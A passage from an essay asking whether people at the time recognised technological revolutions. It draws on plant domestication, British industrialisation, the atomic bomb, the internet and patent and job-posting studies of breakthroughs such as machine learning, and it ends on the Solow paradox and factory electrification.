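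One reply is that domestication is a property of populations. Spengler and colleagues argue that a single tough ear is not evidence of domestication, and that archaeobotanists should look for a high share of tough ears across a whole collection of remains. This does not fully answer the objection, because a field of half-shedding emmer would also distort that share.

Barley is better evidence for slow change. A single mutation can keep the whole ear intact, so the half-ear problem is much less serious, yet barley took nearly as long as einkorn. Changes in harvest time would tend to scatter the counts up and down, and it is hard to see why they would push the counts in one direction for three thousand years. Genetic evidence also supports the slow account, since *A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication* finds several regional origins followed by a long period of cultivation.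 The slow account therefore seems more likely, at least for barley and rice, but Spengler and colleagues report that there is still no consensus.

Although domestication was slow, the people involved were thinking ahead. Brown (2018), in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, points out that even weeding a wild stand takes foresight, because the benefit comes a year later and only if people leave some of the grain uneaten. Sowing and improving the soil take more foresight still. In Brown's account, people did these things to get a better harvest, and domesticated plants were a by-product.

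### What a farmer could have known

People who sowed barley knew they were growing a crop, but to recognise a technological revolution they would have had to foresee that farming would change how most people lived, and for a very long time it did not. At Kuahuqiao, in the lower Yangtze region, people had grown rice for at least 2,000 years and still lived mainly on acorns and other wild plants, so a villager there would have been right to think of rice as a minor food.

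Some early attempts at cultivation did not last. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* argues that people at Ohalo II, a camp in Israel about 23,000 years old, tried growing cereals on a small scale, with no sign that anyone continued. Someone there who predicted a world of farmers would have been right, but about four hundred generations too early. At Chogha Golan in Iran, barley with domesticated features appeared about 10,200 years ago and then disappeared, according to *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture*.

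If the average rates estimated from plant remains are roughly correct, no farmer could have detected the domestication of barley in a lifetime, and without records nobody could compare one century with another. For this change, that supports the strongest version of the claim well: people at the time did not have enough evidence to recognise what was happening. The argument would fail if the dissenters were right. Hillman and Davies estimated that einkorn could have become domesticated in 20 to 200 years, or one to eight human generations, and at the fast end of that range people would have seen their crop change.

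Plant remains cannot show what anyone believed. People may have told stories about ancestors who lived entirely by hunting and gathering, but plant remains would not preserve them. Nor can researchers calculate how long the first farmers took to recognise the change, because no date of recognition is known. Agriculture should therefore not count as a revolution that contemporaries failed to recognise, since nobody knows of a contemporary who had good evidence of it and missed it, or of one who foresaw it.

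### Childe's revolution

In 1934, the Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe described the beginnings of agriculture as a revolution. In *Man Makes Himself* (1936), he named it the Neolithic Revolution and gave it a chapter of its own. As Frieman recounts in *'Revolutions So Remote'*, Childe held that the ages of prehistory had begun with economic revolutions like the Industrial Revolution, a term already in use. The name came more than 11,000 years after the first changes in the cereals, but this delay reflects how recently archaeology began more than anything about the farmers.

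Childe did not know how long the change had taken. Radiocarbon dating did not exist yet, and he warned readers that dates before 3000 BCE were "just guesses". *The Urban Revolution* (Childe, 1950) defines a revolution as the culmination of a gradual economic change, marked by a dramatic rise in population that would appear as a bend in the graph if anyone had kept figures. Childe did not mean that the change was sudden, so the slow pace of domestication is no objection to his use of the word.

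Many archaeologists reject the idea of a Neolithic Revolution because it suggests that farming was invented at one moment in one place. Childe's book gives the impression that farming began only once, in the Near East. Evidence now suggests that it began in many places, that the same crops were domesticated repeatedly, and that some people took up cultivation and later dropped it. Frieman also objects to Childe's assumption that small societies seldom invent anything, and calls the Neolithic Revolution a "limited, post hoc assessment" that picks out some changes because they matter to us. The criticism of a single origin is clearly right. The complaint about hindsight is also fair, but it applies to every revolution historians have named. Agriculture still qualifies as a technological revolution under the definition used here.

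Childe's vocabulary spread well beyond archaeology. Greene, in *V. Gordon Childe and the vocabulary of revolutionary change*, traces its influence on historians of technology into the 1990s. Brami (2019), in *The Invention of Prehistory and the Rediscovery of Europe*, attributes the scheme of Neolithic, urban and industrial revolutions partly to Marxist theory, in which history moves through revolutionary stages. People who now cite agriculture and industry as two examples of one pattern are relying on a similarity that Childe built into his scheme, so the two cases are not independent evidence for that pattern.

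## Industrialisation: what contemporaries wrote and when it was named

Unlike the first farmers, people who lived through British industrialisation wrote a great deal about their economy. Some of the most able expected growth to stop, while others described an unprecedented upheaval. They wrote decades apart, so their views need to be considered alongside the evidence each had.

### Smith, Malthus and the limits of the land

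Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, five years after Arkwright opened his mill at Cromford. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, finds no sign that Smith was aware of the coming change, although James Watt had worked for years in a Glasgow University workshop a few yards from Smith's lecture rooms. Watt also didn't know where his own experiments would lead.

Smith expected growth to level off. He thought a country could acquire only the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low. Wrigley (2003) explains in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that Smith based this partly on interest rates. Private borrowers with good credit paid about 3% in Holland and 3.5% to 4.5% in England, and rates were higher still in Scotland and France, which were less developed. Smith inferred that investors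 run short of profitable projects as a country gets richer. To him, Holland seemed close to the limit, with England some way behind.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8), while the food supply grows at best arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4). David Ricardo added in 1817 that a growing country has to farm poorer land, or work its existing land harder, for a smaller return. Both men thought nature had set these limits.

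Wrigley thinks contemporaries missed a change in the supply of energy. All production uses energy, and in Smith's day most of it came from plants, which fed people and draught animals and supplied wood for heat. Plants capture only 0.1–0.4% of the sunlight that reaches them, so the land could supply only a limited amount of energy each year. Growth therefore made further growth harder, because land used to grow wood for an ironworks could not also grow food for its workers.

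Coal eased this conflict, because it stores plant growth from millions of years. Wrigley quotes a rule of thumb from the historian R. P. Sieferle that burning one ton of coal a year frees one hectare of woodland. By the early nineteenth century, British mines were producing over 20 million tons a year, equivalent to some 20 million hectares of woodland, or nearly the whole area of Great Britain. So the limit Ricardo described in 1817 was already easing in his own country.

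Their view was reasonable on the evidence they had, especially in Smith's case. The Dutch had grown rich in much the same way a century earlier. By the 1670s only about 40% of Dutch workers were in agriculture, a share that England reached around 1800. Yet the Dutch economy stagnated in the eighteenth century, even though it had its own cheap fuel, peat. British output per head was also barely growing when Smith wrote, by 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1780 on modern estimates.

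Smith could see coal fires, and coal had been replacing wood in British industry since long before he was born. But it would have been hard to see coal as a way past the limits of the land without the general concept of energy, which makes bread, firewood and horses sources of the same thing. Physicists only worked out that concept in the mid-nineteenth century. Darwin had a similar problem in his Welsh valley, where the evidence was in plain view but he lacked the idea that explained it.

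Later economists had less excuse for failing to recognise industrialisation. When John Stuart Mill was writing in the mid-nineteenth century, railways and steam-driven mills were all around him. He still held that diminishing returns from land must eventually affect manufacturing too, though he also saw grounds for hope.

### Witnesses who saw something new

Some writers noticed the new machines early. In 1788 the agricultural writer Arthur Young said of the woollen industry that "a revolution is in the making" (quoted by Katigbak in *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants*). A year later the journalist William Combe wrote that Arkwright's spinning machine had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) treats Combe's remark as one of the first signs of a new account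 of industrial history. Both men were right about manufacturing, but neither predicted in these remarks how most people would come to live.

By the 1810s, writers were making much bigger claims. The poet Robert Southey wrote in 1812 that a "tremendous change" had affected all classes over the previous forty years, and he named machinery as one of its chief causes. Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, wrote in *Observations on the Effect of the Manufacturing System* (1815, quoted here from the second edition of 1817) that Britain had been "essentially agricultural" until thirty or forty years earlier. He attributed the change chiefly to the inventions behind the cotton trade, and he cited the 1811 census, which had counted 1,129,049 families in trade and manufacturing and only 895,998 in agriculture.

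Owen saw that the change was large and still advancing rapidly, but he wrongly thought it "highly probable" that British exports had already peaked. Exports of English and Scottish linen alone more than doubled between 1820 and 1833, according to figures Engels collected in *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845).

Hardy recounts that many people shared Owen's doubt that the boom would last. They worried that the long wars with France had artificially inflated British manufacturing, and the downturns that followed the peace of 1815 seemed to confirm this. The recovery of the early 1820s largely removed the doubt. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had been away since before 1792 would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". Two years later he backed a campaign for a statue of Watt in Westminster Abbey, an honour no inventor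 had received before. In the following years, Hardy writes, the belief that cotton and steam had transformed Britain became an orthodoxy.

The essayist Thomas Carlyle, in *Signs of the Times* (1829), called his period the "Mechanical Age" and saw "a mighty change in our whole manner of existence". He described weavers and sailors giving way to machines, and a device that hatched chickens by steam, but he was most interested in how people had begun to think mechanically. He also noted that wealth was growing and the gap between rich and poor was widening. He left this to the economists, calling it a more important question than any they had yet tackled.

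In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, reported that for every 100 people in agriculture, England had 200 in other work, France 50 and Italy 31. Using the latest census, he also reported that Manchester's population had grown by 151% in thirty years and Great Britain's by about 52%. The book sold 3,000 copies within two months.

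Engels thought England had changed at least as much between 1760 and 1844 as France had between the old monarchy and the revolution of July 1830. He wrote that inventions had caused an industrial revolution, "as is well known", but that people were "only now beginning" to recognise its historical importance. He also wrongly predicted that English workers would soon rise in a revolt that would make the French Revolution look like child's play.

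These writers are famous partly because they turned out to be right, so the list probably makes their contemporaries look more perceptive than they were. Liverpool's speech is better evidence of general opinion, because a prime minister addressing Parliament has little reason to present eccentric theories.

The witnesses also exaggerated how sudden the change was. In 1800 only about 40% of Englishmen worked on the land, compared with 65% to 80% of men on the Continent, and Wrigley argues that England had pulled ahead well before then. So Owen's "essentially agricultural" Britain of the 1780s was an overstatement, and Engels was wrong to say that England had been "a country like every other" sixty or eighty years before he wrote. Hardy explains that people looked at cotton exports and steam engines, and paid little attention to the slow movement of workers into crafts and commerce over the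 previous centuries.

### Where the name came from

French speakers used the name long before it was common in English. Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, mentions that people in 1799 thought the Industrial Revolution was already under way in France. Katigbak cites an 1827 headline in the newspaper *Le Moniteur Universel*, "Grande Révolution Industrielle", which also referred to French industry.

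The next use that people usually cite, from 1837, is less well documented. Brewminate's *A History of the Industrial Revolution* credits it to the revolutionary socialist Louis-Auguste Blanqui, but it was almost certainly his brother Adolphe, the economist. A library record lists *Histoire de l'économie politique*, a lecture course from about 1836, under Adolphe's name.

According to Hardy, Engels took the phrase from continental economists. Engels wrote his book in German, and recalled in an 1892 preface that an American had translated it into English only in 1885. By then the phrase had reached English readers through the historian Arnold Toynbee's *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution in England*, published in 1884, shortly after his death. The Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Industrial Revolution* credits Toynbee with popularising the phrase in English but not with inventing it.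 The French were not much quicker to adopt it widely. The historian François Jarrige writes in L'Histoire's *L'âge industriel* (2021) that it became established in France between 1850 and 1900.

The name became common in English more than a century after Cromford and about sixty years after Liverpool's speech. The delay had little practical effect, since Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802, long before the name was common.

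Toynbee's lectures combined the views of earlier witnesses. Hardy points out that Toynbee adopted their shared belief in a late eighteenth-century take-off, and later writers repeated it. *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution* quotes one textbook author who wrote in 1896 that "the change was sudden and violent". Modern historians who date the start of the revolution to about 1770 agree with Southey and Owen, but this agreement is weak evidence for the date because the historians partly inherited it from them.

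### How fast output really grew

For a while, economic statistics seemed to confirm a sudden change. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates for the whole British economy that showed output per head starting to rise much faster after 1785. By their figures, output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831.

Nicholas Crafts revised these estimates in 1985, using better data and different assumptions. Wrigley calculates that they imply a rise of only 29% over the same period, or about 0.35% a year. Crafts's rates for the separate periods are 0.01% a year for 1760–80, 0.35% for 1780–1801 and 0.52% for 1801–31. (Compounded, these rounded rates give about 26%, a little less than Wrigley's figure.)

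Historians' estimates of the size of Britain's economy in the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed, so if growth was slower than previously thought, the economy must have been larger to begin with. Crafts's rates imply that British output in 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had thought. Deane later tentatively accepted that the acceleration was the end of a long evolution.

One industry can change rapidly while the economy as a whole grows slowly. Wrigley borrows an example from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, in which a modern sector makes up a tenth of the economy and grows at 4% a year while the rest grows at 1%. Total growth is only 1.3% a year at first. The modern sector takes about 75 years to match the traditional one in size, and even then total growth is only 2.5% a year.

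What an adult would have noticed over thirty years therefore depended heavily on what he was looking at. The figures below follow from the rates and totals given by Wrigley, Babbage and Engels:

| What a person might have watched | Change over thirty years |
| --- | --- |
| Output per head, 1760–90 (Crafts) | +4% |
| Output per head, 1801–31 (Crafts) | +17% |
| Output per head, at the average rate for 1760–1831 (Crafts) | +11% |
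| Output per head, at the average rate for 1760–1831 (Deane and Cole) | +30% |
| Population of Great Britain, 1801–31 | +52% |
| Population of Manchester, 1801–31 | +151% |
| Raw cotton imports, at the average rate from the early 1770s to 1841 | about eightfold |

A rise of 11% in thirty years is hard to notice. Somebody who produced £20 worth of goods a year at the age of twenty would have produced about £22 at fifty, and one bad harvest could hide the difference. Many workers saw even less improvement, because wages rose more slowly than output. But anyone in Manchester could see that the town had more than doubled in size, and merchants and ministers could read the import figures for cotton.

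Wrigley also thinks growth rates are the wrong place to look for the revolution. By the early nineteenth century the English population was growing fast enough to double in little more than forty years. In any earlier period, such growth would probably have reduced output per head, but this time output per head rose slightly. On this view, growth was revolutionary because it did not die away. That is hard for contemporaries to recognise, because they can only notice the absence of a slowdown after the time when they would have expected one. Smith could not have observed this in 1776, but Mill later could, at least in part.

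### Whether there was a revolution at all

Some historians have concluded from the slow growth that "industrial revolution" is the wrong name. Cameron (1990), in *La révolution industrielle manquée*, calls the term "a misnomer without scientific basis" and blames Toynbee, whom he describes as a naive social reformer and not a scholar. According to Katigbak, Cameron objects that people improved machinery slowly and continuously throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so no change was abrupt enough to count as a revolution.

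Plenty of evidence supports Cameron. English coal output rose from 0.2 million tons a year in the 1550s to 3 million in 1680, and a large water-powered silk mill was running in Derby in 1721, fifty years before Cromford. Komlos gives both examples and adds that the modern sector still employed fewer than 20% of British workers in 1841. Agriculture, domestic service and construction were three of the four largest employers in mid-century England. The English day labourer who spent his life digging ditches until 1820 was quite typical.

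Komlos nevertheless rejects the word "misnomer". He argues that the change was slow by the standards of politics but fast on a scale of centuries, and that workers moved out of agriculture at an unprecedented pace. Like Wrigley, he gives most weight to the fact that the population grew rapidly without the famine that had followed earlier expansions. He also thinks historians have concentrated too much on Britain. In Bohemia and Moravia, for example, the industrial workforce grew by about 4% a year between 1760 and 1800.

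Other defenders look at particular regions and industries. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argue that recent historians have played down how fast and how far industry changed. The historian François Crouzet, whom Komlos quotes, located the revolution in "a few small districts of England", including south Lancashire and the area around Birmingham, while East Anglia and Cornwall did not industrialise. A national average would therefore show modest growth even if life in Lancashire had changed drastically.

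The regional argument seems right, and it also explains why intelligent people at the time disagreed. A Manchester doctor and a Norfolk farmer could each describe their own area accurately and reach opposite conclusions about the country.

Cameron objects mostly to the word "revolution". If a revolution has to be sudden, Britain did not have one. But industrialisation clearly meets the definition used here, although it had not yet reached most workers by 1841.

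### How late recognition was

The early 1820s are a reasonable date for when informed people in Britain broadly agreed that the country was being transformed, about fifty years after Arkwright's mill of 1771. But recognition came early relative to the economic effects. Output per head began to grow substantially faster only in the middle decades of the nineteenth century, and steam contributed little to productivity before 1830. Liverpool, Carlyle and Babbage could all describe a transformed country while most of its workers were still in traditional trades because they were looking at cotton, engines and towns, where the change was concentrated.

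This shows that by 1832 people could have judged the size of the change from the evidence available. They probably could have in 1815 too, when Owen had trade figures and a census to work from. In 1776 they may well have been unable to, when growth was negligible and the Dutch precedent suggested otherwise.

The Industrial Revolution got its name late in English, but the French had the phrase decades earlier, and British politicians dealt with the change without a name for it. The British case most strongly supports the claim that contemporaries misjudged how far the change would go, although they knew from about 1815 that something very large was happening. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected far too little growth, and Mill still did when the railways were running. Owen thought exports had peaked when they still had a long way to grow. Engels expected the change to end in a bloody revolution.

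## Technologies recognised early, and those hailed by mistake

Informed people in Britain took about fifty years to agree that industry was transforming their country. The atomic bomb is a counterexample, because the US government called it revolutionary on the day the public first heard of it.

### The atomic bomb

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006) recounts that the White House announced the American bombing of Hiroshima at 11 a.m. on 6 August 1945. President Harry Truman (1945) said in *Statement by the President Announcing the Use of the A-Bomb at Hiroshima* that the bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT and over two thousand times the blast of the largest bomb used before it. He called it "a new and revolutionary increase in destruction". He also promised to ask Congress to consider a commission to control atomic power, and Congress passed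 the Atomic Energy Act the following year.

People recognised the importance of the atomic bomb quickly, mainly because it did not have to spread to matter. Steam engines changed the economy only after thousands of firms had bought them and reorganised their work around them, but one bomb destroyed most of a city in a morning. People could also express its power in a familiar unit, tons of explosive. And because the project was secret until it succeeded, the public never saw the weak early versions that make most inventions easy to dismiss.

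Truman recognised the weapon's power, but he could not have known that the Nagasaki bomb, three days later, would be the last nuclear weapon used in war for at least eighty years.

The atomic bomb is strong evidence that people can sometimes tell at the time that something important has happened. It is weaker evidence about technological revolutions, because nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy far more than how most people work and live.

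### The internet

The internet is a better test because it changed how most people live, but had to spread first. Two articles are often cited as proof that people at the time missed its importance.

In February 1995, Newsweek published "The Internet? Bah!" by the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll. The article, reprinted in The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, said that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Stoll also gave a sarcastic "Uh, sure" to a forecast by Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab, that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet.

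Stoll knew the internet well. Poynter (2015) quotes him as saying that he had been online for two decades and had caught a hacker or two. But WJC (2018) points out in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* that Stoll's 1995 book had little to say about the World Wide Web, which became popular only that year, with easy graphical browsers and better search engines. Stoll may have been misled by his long experience, which was mostly of an older internet that was much harder to use. He was right about some things, though. He complained that the internet had no editors or reviewers, so users could not tell what to ignore, and many people would say the same today.

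The economist Paul Krugman predicted in the technology magazine Red Herring that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had (*Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, 1998). He based this on a flaw he saw in Metcalfe's law, which states that the number of potential connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users, so that doubling the users roughly quadruples the connections. Krugman objected that most of these connections are worthless because "most people have nothing to say to each other".

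This is a fair criticism of the law, but it does not imply that growth would "slow drastically", as Krugman expected. If each person wants to reach only fifty others, useful connections grow in proportion to the number of users rather than its square, but a network of a billion people still has 25 billion useful connections.

Krugman also predicted that productivity growth would fall back in 1998 and that within ten years the phrase "information economy" would sound silly. Econlib (2014) quotes him later admitting that he had been sceptical about a productivity boom "and I was wrong, OK?" BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* partly defends him, treating the claim that people have nothing to say to each other as a total failure but finding the claim about economic impact more arguable.

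If anything, the two articles show that people at the time generally recognised the internet's importance. Both men knew they were arguing against the prevailing view. Stoll was attacking what he called a "most trendy and oversold community", and Krugman opened with the words "Everyone knows we are living in a time of spectacular technological progress".

### What the early believers expected

Some politicians had taken computer networks seriously years earlier. The US *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991* provided for a national network linking researchers, educators and libraries, parts of which were to carry a gigabit per second by 1996. The Act authorised about $2.8 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Energy, though this covered supercomputers and software as well as the network. The American Library Association (1991) told the Senate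 that the network "could revolutionize" research and education.

Gore (1991), who sponsored the bill, went further than the Act in *Statement of Senator Al Gore*. He correctly predicted that the technology would lead to fast networks in people's homes, giving them "oceans of electronic information" and letting them talk face to face with anyone anywhere. He also correctly predicted a digital library that pupils in poor or isolated schools could use.

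His sense of scale was much less accurate. He planned for a network of just over a million people by 1996, but tens of millions were using the internet by then. The comparison is a little unfair, because he was describing a research network and not everything that might grow out of it. But he did not mention shopping, or the possibility that ordinary people would spend hours a day reading each other's writing. Congress wanted the network to encourage private commercial networks, but it left open whether companies selling information could use the public one, and asked for a report on this within a year.

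So people foresaw access to information by 1991 at the latest, and online commerce by early 1995, when Negroponte's forecast was familiar enough for Stoll to mock. Predictions of mass conversation between strangers are harder to find in these early statements, and Krugman ruled it out in 1998.

Investors were the most enthusiastic believers in the internet. WJC describes the 1995 stock market debut of the browser company Netscape as "stunning", and by 2000 people were citing share prices as evidence of the internet's importance. In an online discussion that May, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to Krugman's forecast, arguing that the network equipment maker Cisco alone must be worth more than the world's whole fax-machine industry. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Krugman was allowing himself "a little hyperbole" (Hanson (2000), *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K*).

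Bostrom was right about the internet, but Cisco's share price was poor evidence for it. Cisco lost most of its value over the next two years. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, fell by more than three-quarters from its peak in March 2000 and took fifteen years to recover. Someone who bought at the peak had recognised a technological revolution but still lost money for most of that time, because people can recognise a revolution and know little about how fast profits will come or which companies will earn them.

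By the late 1990s, informed people broadly agreed that the internet was a major change, even though most Americans were not yet online. Recognition therefore took less than ten years, counting from the public release of the web in 1991. Counting from the 1969 start of ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, it took nearly thirty, but for much of that time only researchers could use the network.

### Technologies that did not remake society

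Nuclear technology was recognised instantly, but it also prompted a famous mistaken prediction. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Reactors now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, and households still pay for what they use.

Strauss was hardly alone in expecting too much. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations that he thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Krugman reread the book for his 1998 column and counted about a third that had happened. The failures included:

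- radical new sources of power
- dramatically cheaper ways of building
- undersea cities
- robots that clean houses, which Kahn doubted would exist by 1984 but thought almost certain by 2000

Kahn also expected all this progress to give people a 30-hour working week and 13 weeks of holiday a year.

Yet Kahn's successes were impressive. He predicted pocket phones, video recorders and home satellite dishes. He also predicted that most people would have computers at home and use them to search databases and communicate, which is a decent description of the internet two years before ARPANET. Krugman could not think of any important technology since 1967 that was missing from Kahn's list.

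Kahn was far too confident about the first hundred innovations, but he was fairly good at telling better prospects from worse ones. He also listed 25 "somewhat unlikely" innovations, and by Krugman's count none of them had happened. If each had independently had the same one-in-three chance as the first hundred, the probability that none would happen would have been about 1 in 25,000.

These counts are rough. Krugman was arguing that technology had disappointed, so he had some reason to count strictly, and it is easy to miss what a list leaves out when working from it. He also counted innovations that existed even if, like video recorders, they did not remake society.

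### Why a list of missed revolutions is not enough

A contemporary judgement of a technology can turn out in four ways.

| | The technology transformed society | It did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People at the time hailed it** | Correct recognition: the internet, by the late 1990s | False alarm: electricity too cheap to meter |
| **They did not** | Missed revolution: industrial growth, as Adam Smith saw it in 1776 | Correct dismissal: an improved cover for petroleum lamps |

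Collections of bad predictions usually feature missed revolutions, with a few false alarms. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) notes that people keep rediscovering and sharing Stoll's column because it was so wrong. Nobody shares the correct predictions from 1995 that some now-forgotten gadget would fail, though there must have been thousands of them.

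The trouble is that the same list of missed revolutions is compatible with very good judgement and with very bad judgement. Imagine two groups of experts who each assess 1,000 technologies and each miss five revolutions:

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed revolutions | 5 | 5 |
| Correct recognitions | 45 | 5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 200 |
| Correct dismissals | 900 | 790 |
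| Share of revolutions missed | 10% | 50% |
| Share of hailed technologies that mattered | 47% | 2% |

To tell these groups apart, a critic would have to count the revolutions each group recognised and the false alarms it raised, not just the five misses.

By Krugman's count, Kahn missed nothing important, and about a third of what he hailed came about. Stoll and Krugman himself made the opposite error and underestimated the internet. But adding up individual forecasters doesn't show whether society recognised a technology, because in any public debate somebody will be right and somebody wrong. Society's recognition of the internet depends on what most informed people thought, and Stoll and Krugman are a poor guide to that because they knew they were in the minority.

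### Breakthroughs in the patent record

Researchers have recently tried to replace anecdotes with systematic data on many technologies. This avoids choosing examples by their outcome, but how useful each method is for early recognition depends on how much later information it needs.

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the texts of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that an important patent is unlike what came before it and like what came after. The score for each patent is

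importance = similarity to patents of the next ten years / similarity to patents of the previous five years

Similarity depends on shared words, with more weight on words that were rare in earlier patents. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". It is unlike earlier patents and similar to many later ones, so its score is high. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating current ignition system is similar to both earlier and later patents, which lowers its score.

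The method works reasonably well on average. Across about 250 famous patents, the mean rank was the 74th percentile, compared with the 54th when ranked by citations. But pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom 20%. Enrico Fermi's patents on the nuclear reactor all scored highly, though nuclear power never had the effect that Strauss promised. A patent can lead to many further inventions without changing how most people live.

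The standard score cannot give early warning because it requires ten years of later patents. Kelly and colleagues also tested a version that used only patents filed within about a year. Patents at the 90th percentile on this measure went on to receive 20–25% more citations than those at the median. This is a real but weak signal, and citations do not measure social change. The rarity that undid the predictions about diplomatic cables is also a problem here. Kelly and colleagues call the top 10% of patents breakthroughs, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of patents.

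Models may be able to identify important technologies without data from later patents. *Using Machine Learning to Predict High-Impact General Technologies* describes models that used only a patent's own text and bibliographic details. In a test sample, they identified 80 of the 100 patents that proved useful across the widest range of fields. The cable model found only 16% of the important cases, but too many false alarms could still make a model that finds 80% unreliable.

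### Company talk and job postings

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, looked for new technologies instead of single patents. They searched about three million patents for two-word phrases that were not in ordinary use before 1970, kept those that appeared in highly cited patents, and used Wikipedia to discard phrases that did not describe technologies, which left 1,286 technologies. They then counted how often each was mentioned in job postings and in earnings calls, the quarterly conversations between company executives and investors.

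One study dates a technology's emergence to the first year in which it reached 100 citation-weighted patents, followed by five years of growth of at least 10% a year. By this definition, the smartphone emerged in 2001, social networking in 2003 and the self-driving car in 2007. The study gives both 1992 and 1994 for machine learning.

Nobody could have known these early dates at the time. Confirming five years of growth takes five years, and the researchers averaged each year's figure with the two years on either side, which adds two more. The signal for smartphones could therefore have appeared no earlier than 2008, a year after the first iPhone went on sale. For machine learning, the earliest possible date was 1999 or 2001, more than a decade before most people had heard of it.

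Even so, an observer in 2001 could not have used the emergence date to tell that machine learning would matter more than debit cards or flash memory, which also emerged in the early 1990s. Earnings calls narrow the field, since only 276 of the technologies came up in more than 100 calls. But the researchers' data on calls begin in 2002, and a count up to 2019 measures what executives eventually cared about.

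Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, came closest to a test that people could run at the time. They took 21 technologies from the "hype cycle" lists, in which the consultancy Gartner tries to record whatever is attracting attention each year. Because Gartner listed them while they were still emerging, the sample includes some that disappointed.

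They then searched 202 million American job postings from 2010 to 2019 for signs of a general-purpose technology. For each technology, they measured how evenly its postings were spread across industries, the number and share that were for research jobs, and how evenly those research jobs were spread. They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has an equal share and 1 if a single industry has all the postings.

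Machine learning did not stand out in 2010, but by 2019 it ranked near the top on all four measures and had more research postings than any other technology on the list. The job postings also helped predict the number of patents five years later, even after accounting for past patents. Goldfarb and colleagues published this in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Later patent data are consistent with these findings. Scherer (2026), in *AI patent surge signals broader global and industrial reach*, reports a World Intellectual Property Organization finding that generative AI patents boomed over two years and spread into industries such as utilities and manufacturing.

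| Method | Later information it needs | Earliest possible signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly and colleagues, standard score | Ten years of patents | Ten years after filing |
| Kelly and colleagues, short version | About one year of patents | About one year after filing |
| Kalyani and colleagues | Seven years of patents | Machine learning 1999 or 2001, smartphones 2008 |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | None beyond the current year's job postings | Machine learning between 2010 and 2019 |

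The patent dates make these technologies look recognisable earlier than they were. The patent office takes about three years on average to grant an application, and Kalyani and colleagues weighted patents by citations counted up to 2018, which people could not have known at the time.

Job postings have their own weaknesses. Goldfarb and colleagues had to leave out mobile phones because the category was too broad to match to a job skill, so their method could not have assessed one of the most important technologies of the period. The method also only ranks technologies, with no score above which one counts as general-purpose. A low rank may just mean that it is too early to tell, as the researchers warn in the case of quantum computing.

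Economists had already suggested that machine learning was a general-purpose technology, so the job postings mostly confirmed an existing view. The postings were arguably more useful for identifying false alarms. Other researchers had made the same claim for blockchain, 3D printing, nanotechnology and the internet of things, but Goldfarb and colleagues found that all four were unlikely to qualify in their current form.

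## How long adoption takes, and how long statistics take to show it

By 2019 job postings indicated that machine learning was an unusually broad technology, but it had done little to change how much Americans produced per hour. Computers had been at a similar stage a generation earlier. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

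The two obvious explanations both turned out to be partly right. One is that computers had not had much effect yet, because firms were still learning to use them. The other is that they had an effect that the statistics missed.

### Factories built for steam

The economic historian Paul David answered Solow in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) with the history of factory electrification. Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until the early 1920s.

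A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned iron shafts that ran through the building. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and they put machines where the belts could reach them, even if workers then had to carry half-finished goods back and forth. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor.

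The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Firms could then build light single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But an owner with a sound steam mill had little reason to knock it down, so unit drive spread largely as firms built new factories. Electricity also had to become cheap, which took until roughly the First World War.

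David found that the growth of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined.

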